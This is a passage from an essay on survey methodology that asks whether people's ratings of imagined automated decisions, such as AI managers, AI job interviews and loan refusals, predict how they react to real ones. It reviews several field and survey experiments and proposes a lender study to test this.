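Respondents in different years may picture different systems when they read the same words. Many of Lee's respondents imagined a program that searched applications for keywords. Someone who reads "an algorithm" today may picture a chatbot that can discuss the application with them. If ratings rise, people may have become more tolerant of automated decisions, or they may be imagining a much better system. Researchers could ask respondents each year what they think the system can do, and describe its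 abilities in one version of the scenario but not in another.

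## Do ratings predict how people react to real decisions?

A bank that pays for a survey on its refusal letters usually wants to know how many refused customers will appeal or move to another bank, and whether a better letter would change that. Behavioural validity is how well survey answers match what people do when the decision is real. Hypothetical bias is the error caused by asking about an imagined choice.

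A survey can be right about one aspect of behaviour and wrong about another. Suppose people say in a survey whether they would appeal against a refusal, and the bank later counts the appeals it gets:

| Share who appeal | No explanation | With explanation | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the survey | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| In reality | 8% | 6% | −2 points |

The survey results are badly wrong about the level of appeals but right about the direction of the explanation's effect. Whether they are right about the size of the effect depends on the measure, because the explanation reduces appeals by 15 points in one row and 2 in the other, but by a quarter in both. A bank needs the level to decide how many staff to hire for appeals. It needs only the direction to choose between two letters, and the size to decide whether the better letter is worth its cost.

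### Why survey answers may miss

Survey respondents don't face the consequences of their answers. They can say they would appeal without spending an evening on it, or say they would accept a refusal without having to manage without the money, so they can overstate or understate how strongly they would react. *Revealed preferences for policy experiments* (Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse, 2025) cites earlier work showing that people overstate what they would pay for goods that have no market price, on average by a factor of up to three.

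Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2024) give three more reasons in *Toward human-centered AI management*, and expect all three to make answers about AI managers too negative. People tend to overestimate how strongly and how long an event will upset them. Most respondents have never worked under an AI manager, so they rely on news coverage, which is mostly unfavourable (stories about Amazon's warehouses, for example). Respondents may also answer an easier question than the one they were asked, such as how they feel today about losing their human manager instead of how they would feel after months under an AI one.

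Scenarios also rarely specify whether the person can appeal or leave, although this matters a lot to respondents. In a survey of 488 UK citizens, Dong and colleagues found that people who thought AI managers would leave them no way to appeal were less willing to accept them (a correlation of −0.43). Perceived competence was much more weakly correlated with acceptance (0.15). In reality, a warehouse worker usually can't ask for a human manager back, while a bank customer may be able to demand a human review or try another lender. Ratings can therefore be a poor guide to behaviour when respondents imagine different options from the ones people actually have.

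Workers who already have AI managers often describe them more favourably than survey respondents expect. But this evidence is probably too positive, because workers who hated the arrangement may have left, and those who stayed may worry that their employer will see their answers.

### Workers judged for a bonus

Dong and colleagues tried to avoid both problems by giving people a small real job. They paid 504 MTurk workers to complete a 100-question personality test, which took about 15 minutes. Workers knew that either a researcher or an algorithm, assigned at random, would judge whether they had taken the test seriously, and that a $1.30 bonus depended on that judgement. The next day they learned the verdict, which was deliberately wrong for half of them, and rated its fairness.

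In the UK survey, 66% of respondents disapproved of replacing human managers with AI. But in the experiment, workers judged by the algorithm and those judged by the researcher did not differ significantly in perceived fairness, motivation, or willingness to do a similar task again. The verdict mattered far more than who made it. Serious workers who lost the bonus thought this unfair in both groups.

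These results conflict less than they seem to. The 66% is the share of people who disapproved of a general policy, while the experiment measured the difference between two groups' ratings of one verdict. A worker could think that an algorithm had judged the test fairly and still not want one as a boss. The samples also differed. The UK respondents were 47 on average and resembled the general population, while the MTurk workers were about 40 and did paid tasks on a website.

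The stakes were real but small. Losing $1.30 is annoying but far less serious than losing a job, and these workers had no career with the researchers to protect. The 28% who did not return for the second day are less of a concern than they might be, because they left before learning the decision and return rates were similar (74% in the algorithm group and 70% in the other). Still, the people who disliked the process most may have dropped out of both groups.

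A larger problem is that the experiment could have missed a typical gap in fairness ratings. Judging by the degrees of freedom, about 220 of the workers who returned had taken the test seriously. If the true gap were a quarter of a standard deviation, about the average in surveys on personnel decisions, a comparison of 220 people would detect it only about half the time. The researchers also classed 36% of all the workers as not serious, and careless answers tend to hide differences.

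Dong and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 16 and 18 for the hypothesis that serious workers react no differently to unfair treatment by an algorithm than by a human. Factors this high from so few people probably mean that the calculation allowed for enormous differences. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a gap as large as the one Lee found for call-centre evaluations, but it provides little evidence about smaller gaps.

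### Applicants interviewed by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes a much larger experiment at a recruitment firm filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines. The firm received about 70,000 applications and randomly assigned most applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who made a choice, 78% chose the AI.

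The applicants' preference for an AI interviewer contrasts with surveys in which people object to AI in hiring, but it doesn't show that they favoured automated decisions. Human recruiters reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire, and the applicants knew this. Convenience probably also influenced their choice, since the AI was available at any time, including right after the invitation, whereas a human interview meant waiting. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, 69% chose the AI, compared with 82% of those who applied remotely.

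Applicants may also have chosen the interviewer they expected to impress more easily. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a follow-up analysis that treats the choice as strategic in this way. Applicants who chose the AI did have somewhat lower test scores, averaging 3.14 out of 6 in language, compared with 3.37 for those who chose a human.

The groups without a choice are more useful for judging reactions because they were randomly assigned to an AI or human interviewer. Applicants who received an offer accepted it 92.1% of the time after an AI interview and 93.6% of the time after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. But the offer gave them a reason to overlook an odd interview. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI. An average rating can easily hide a small group with such strong objections.

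Applicants also rated the fairness of the two kinds of interview about equally. But few of them answered the firm's survey. The number who answered its question on discrimination comes to roughly 5% of the AI group and 3% of the human group. If people with a bad experience were less likely to reply, and more so in one group than the other, the ratings could look equal when the experiences were not. Jabarian and Henkel did rule out one other worry. They randomly sent some surveys before the hiring decision and some after it, and found no sign that applicants still waiting for a decision gave more flattering answers. (Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the study.)

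An American experiment comes closer to automated decision-making, because some applicants learned that an AI would assess them. Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Brave New World of Hiring*, advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators, and randomly varied the next step for 3,296 applicants:

| Next step | Share who completed it |
|---|---|
| Click a link to confirm interest | 85% |
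| Live online interview with a person | 68% |
| Record answers to set questions | 40% |

The recorded interviews put off many applicants, including well-qualified ones. Applicants told that an AI would assess the recording completed the interview about 3 percentage points less often than those told that humans would. That difference isn't statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 7 points to a rise of about 1. Applicants therefore seem to have minded talking to a camera much more than being scored by software. They had not yet received a decision, so the experiment can't show how they would have reacted to a rejection.

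Avery and colleagues also ran a scenario survey about the same jobs. They asked 606 people with suitable skills to imagine an invitation to either a live or a recorded interview, and to rate from 0 to 10 how likely they were to complete it. The averages were 8.77 for the live interview and 8.01 for the recorded one. Real completion rates were also higher for the live interview, but the gap was 28 percentage points. Read as probabilities, the survey ratings imply rates of 88% and 80%, a gap of only 8 points.

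Avery and colleagues get much closer to the real rates of 68% and 40% by counting only people who answered 9 or 10, which gives 69% and 47%. The cut-off makes sense, since people who are only fairly sure they will do something often don't do it. But nobody could have known beforehand that 9 was the right cut-off, and another kind of decision may need a different one. The survey also didn't vary who would assess the recording, so it tested reactions to the format rather than to AI.

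### The same choice on paper and in practice

Researchers in other fields have tested scenario surveys more strictly, by matching the invented choice closely to a real one. These surveys are often called factorial surveys because they vary several factors at once. Forster and Neugebauer (2024), in *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, sent 3,002 fictitious applications to German employers advertising apprenticeships and recorded which applicants were invited to an interview or a test. Eight weeks later they invited the same employers to take a survey, and 480 did. Each employer saw eight nearly identical applicants, each with a cover letter, a CV and a school certificate, and said whom they would invite.

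In reality, employers invited applicants with Turkish names 7 percentage points less often than applicants with German names. In the survey, the difference was 0.1 percentage points. Employers may not have wanted to admit to discrimination, which is illegal, so Forster and Neugebauer also varied a less sensitive trait, whether the applicant had dropped out of university. They expected the survey to match real behaviour more closely on this trait, but it didn't. Dropping out lowered the chance of an invitation by 5 percentage points in the survey and raised it by 2.8 in reality. The real-world effect could be zero, but the difference between the two results is too large to be due to chance.

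Forster and Neugebauer then looked for respondents whose answers might be more reliable. It did not help to limit the analysis to people with little tendency to give socially desirable answers, people who took their time, or employers who appeared in both parts of the study. Such filters can remove careless respondents, but the remaining respondents are still answering about an imagined decision.

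Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, got a much better match. Until 2003, some Swiss towns held secret ballots on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with a few facts about each applicant, such as age, education and country of origin. They rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than similar applicants from the Netherlands. In 2014 the researchers surveyed 1,979 citizens of the same towns, using invented applicants described by the same facts. They tried several designs:

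| What respondents saw on each screen | Average error in the effects | Largest error | Respondents who accepted everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants side by side in a table | 2 points | 9 points | 56% |
| Two applicants, a paragraph on each | 3 points | 15 points | 63% |
| One applicant in a table | 5 points | 19 points | 70% |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 points | 17 points | 72% |

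The first design reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. The last design found no significant penalty, although it looks most like the real leaflets. It is also the design most like the usual survey on automated decisions.

Hainmueller and colleagues suggest that comparing two applicants made people pay more attention, and that bored respondents accepted everyone, which shrinks every effect. The last column supports this less strongly than it appears to, because respondents who saw applicants in pairs judged twice as many and so had twice as many chances to reject someone. Some respondents who accepted everyone may also have believed that every applicant should be accepted.

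The choice of respondents mattered even more than the survey's design. One version made respondents choose between two applicants. Among voters from the towns, it reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants well. When students and staff at a Zurich university took the same version, the penalty disappeared and the largest error was 28 points. Researchers who want to predict how a bank's customers will behave should therefore survey those customers rather than whoever is available on a platform.

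Neither study compares what people said they would do with what the same people did when they received the same request. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (Kmetty and Stefkovics, 2025) comes closer. In 2022, members of a Hungarian survey panel rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to give researchers their social-media data. Nine months later, the researchers asked them for it. Of the 769 eligible people, 62% consented and 21% handed over their data.

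The correlation between stated willingness and donation was 0.28, so stated willingness explained about 8% of the variation in who donated. Of the people who gave the highest rating, 10, 35% donated, compared with 8% of those who gave the lowest.

The traits that predicted willingness to donate also differed from those that predicted donating. People with an open personality were much more likely to say they were willing, but no more likely to donate. Education had no significant effect on willingness, but the estimated chance of donating rose from under 10% for the least educated to over 30% for graduates. Donors had to download files from Facebook and Google in the right format and upload them again, and Kmetty and Stefkovics think education partly reflects the skill to do this. The real request also contained more detail than the scenarios, and people may have changed their minds over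 the nine months.

### What differed between these tests

| | What people had to do | Survey answers | Real behaviour | Did the survey get the effects right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hainmueller and colleagues, best design | Vote on a stranger's citizenship | 21% rejected | 37% rejected | Mostly |
| Forster and Neugebauer | Invite an applicant | 59% invited | 54% invited | No |
| Avery and colleagues | Record an interview | 47% gave a 9 or 10 | 40% completed it | Direction yes, size only with the right cut-off |
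| Kmetty and Stefkovics | Hand over personal data | Average willingness of 5.1 out of 10 | 21% donated | Not tested, but the predictors differed |

A survey can evidently get the level nearly right but the effects wrong, as with the German employers, or get the effects nearly right but the level wrong, as with the Swiss voters. So a bank whose survey correctly predicted the number of complaints can't assume that the survey was also right about which letter was better.

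Forster and Neugebauer suspect that surveys predict actions better when they take little time or effort, which may explain the pattern, since voting takes little of either and an interview takes up an employer's time. Another possible explanation is that the surveys differed in how much of the real information they could include. Swiss voters decided on the basis of a short leaflet, and the survey could include everything on it. The German employers compared each real applicant with whoever else had applied, which no survey could reproduce. The studies are too few, and differ too much in country, subject and method, to show which explanation matters more.

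These findings apply only partly to people who are subject to automated decisions, because employers and voters decide about someone else. An employer has a reason to hide ethnic discrimination, but someone who thinks a computer's refusal is unfair has little reason to hide that opinion, so this source of error should be smaller in surveys about automated decisions. But an employer can invite any applicant they like, while a refused borrower has only the options that the bank and the law provide.

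The Hungarian study is probably a better guide to appeals, because the people in it decided for themselves and had to make an effort. An appeal also involves forms, documents and some confidence in dealing with institutions. A survey might therefore predict that the customers who trust the bank least will appeal, when in fact mostly the better-educated ones do.

### Thinking a decision unfair and going along with it

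A defender of scenario surveys can reply that most of them are meant to measure moral judgement, not to predict conduct. Forster and Neugebauer partly agree. They note that researchers developed factorial surveys to study judgements and attitudes, and they recommend continuing to use them for that. People comply with many things they consider unjust, such as parking fines and bank charges, because resisting isn't worth the effort. A survey could therefore perfectly measure whether people accept a decision, in the sense of approving of it, without predicting whether they would comply with it.

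Avery and colleagues use a simple rule for when an applicant goes through with an interview, which shows why the two come apart:

probability of success × value of the job − costs ≥ value of the alternatives

The same reasoning applies to an appeal. Suppose Tomasz's next-cheapest lender would cost him £300 more, and he thinks an appeal has a 10% chance of success. It would take two hours, which he values at £15 each. His expected gain is 0.10 × £300 = £30, the same as the value of his time, so he is indifferent between appealing and not appealing. Now suppose he learns something that makes him think the system is rigged. He will rate the refusal as less fair, but he may also lower his estimate of his chances to 5%. His expected gain would then be only £15, less than the value of his time. Anger might make him appeal anyway, but a decision that seems less fair can lead to fewer appeals. A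 bank therefore can't conclude from a low number of appeals that its customers think its decisions are fair.

In the hiring experiment in the Philippines, one group of applicants could choose an AI interviewer. Of those in the group who answered the survey and expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% had still chosen the AI. They may have disliked the technology but wanted an interview that afternoon.

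Chlond and colleagues measured judgement and behaviour separately, although on a different subject. They asked Germans about a programme that helps poor households replace old fridges. The organisers could treat all households alike or randomly give each household one of two treatments to find out which works better.

| Question | Share in favour of the randomised trial |
|---|---|
| Which option is morally most appropriate? | 39% |
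| Which option would you choose? (imagined) | 61% |
| Which option do you choose? (it could affect 200 real households) | 72% |

Of the 33 points between the first row and the last, 22 come from asking people what they would choose instead of what is right. The other 11 come from making the choice real, but some of those may not be hypothetical bias, because people making the real choice could also earn money later by predicting the results, which gave them a reason to want the trial. If ratings of automated decisions work the same way, much of the gap between what people say and do comes from asking about fairness when the researcher wants to know about choices. Asking people what they would choose might close that part of the gap, but making the scenarios more realistic wouldn't.

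The defence doesn't cover surveys that ask whether people would accept a decision, apply to a company or recommend it, because those questions are about conduct. Even a pure fairness rating is partly hypothetical, because people who read that a bank has refused Tomasz may judge the refusal differently from people the bank has just refused. The second group's sense of injustice matters most to a regulator. Researchers therefore need to compare ratings of imagined decisions with ratings of real ones, as well as with behaviour.

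### A study that would settle more

None of these studies has the same people rate an automated decision in advance and then receive it. Kmetty and Stefkovics followed individuals from the scenarios to a real request, but everyone got the same request, so they could not test whether changing it had the effect that the scenarios predicted. They recommend that future studies test this, with less time between the scenarios and the real request.

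Researchers could work with a lender whose software already decides on small loans. People who plan to apply in the next month or two would first read a scenario that matches the lender's real process, including the right to a human review. They would then see one of two refusal letters, chosen at random, one with an explanation and one without. They would rate its fairness and say whether they would ask for a review, apply again or go elsewhere. Later they would apply for a real loan. Those refused would get one of the same two letters, again at random, and answer the same fairness question, and the lender's records would show what they did next.

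Randomising the letters is much easier to justify than randomising the refusals, as long as both letters meet legal requirements. The researchers should also let some applicants skip the first survey. If these people appeal as often as the others, rating an imagined refusal has probably not changed how people react to a real one.

The study could then test all three kinds of prediction. To test the level, researchers would compare the share of people who said they would appeal with the share who did. To test the direction and size, they would compare the effect of the explanation in the scenario with its effect in real life. Because the same people take part in both stages, researchers could also see whether those who gave the harshest ratings were the ones who appealed, and whether people who called the real refusal unfair did nothing about it.

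Such a study would have to be large. If 20% of refused applicants appeal without an explanation and 14% with one, researchers need about 610 refused people for each version of the letter to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the lender refuses half of all applicants, and 28% of participants drop out, as in the experiment by Dong and colleagues, they would need to recruit about 3,400 people. Showing that the survey overstated the effect would take even more people.

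A cheaper study could use decisions that survey platforms already make about their own members, such as who qualifies for better-paid work. The members would have something real to lose, and the platform could count their appeals. But the results might not apply to people who don't do online tasks for a living, or to decisions with longer-lasting effects, such as refusing someone a loan.
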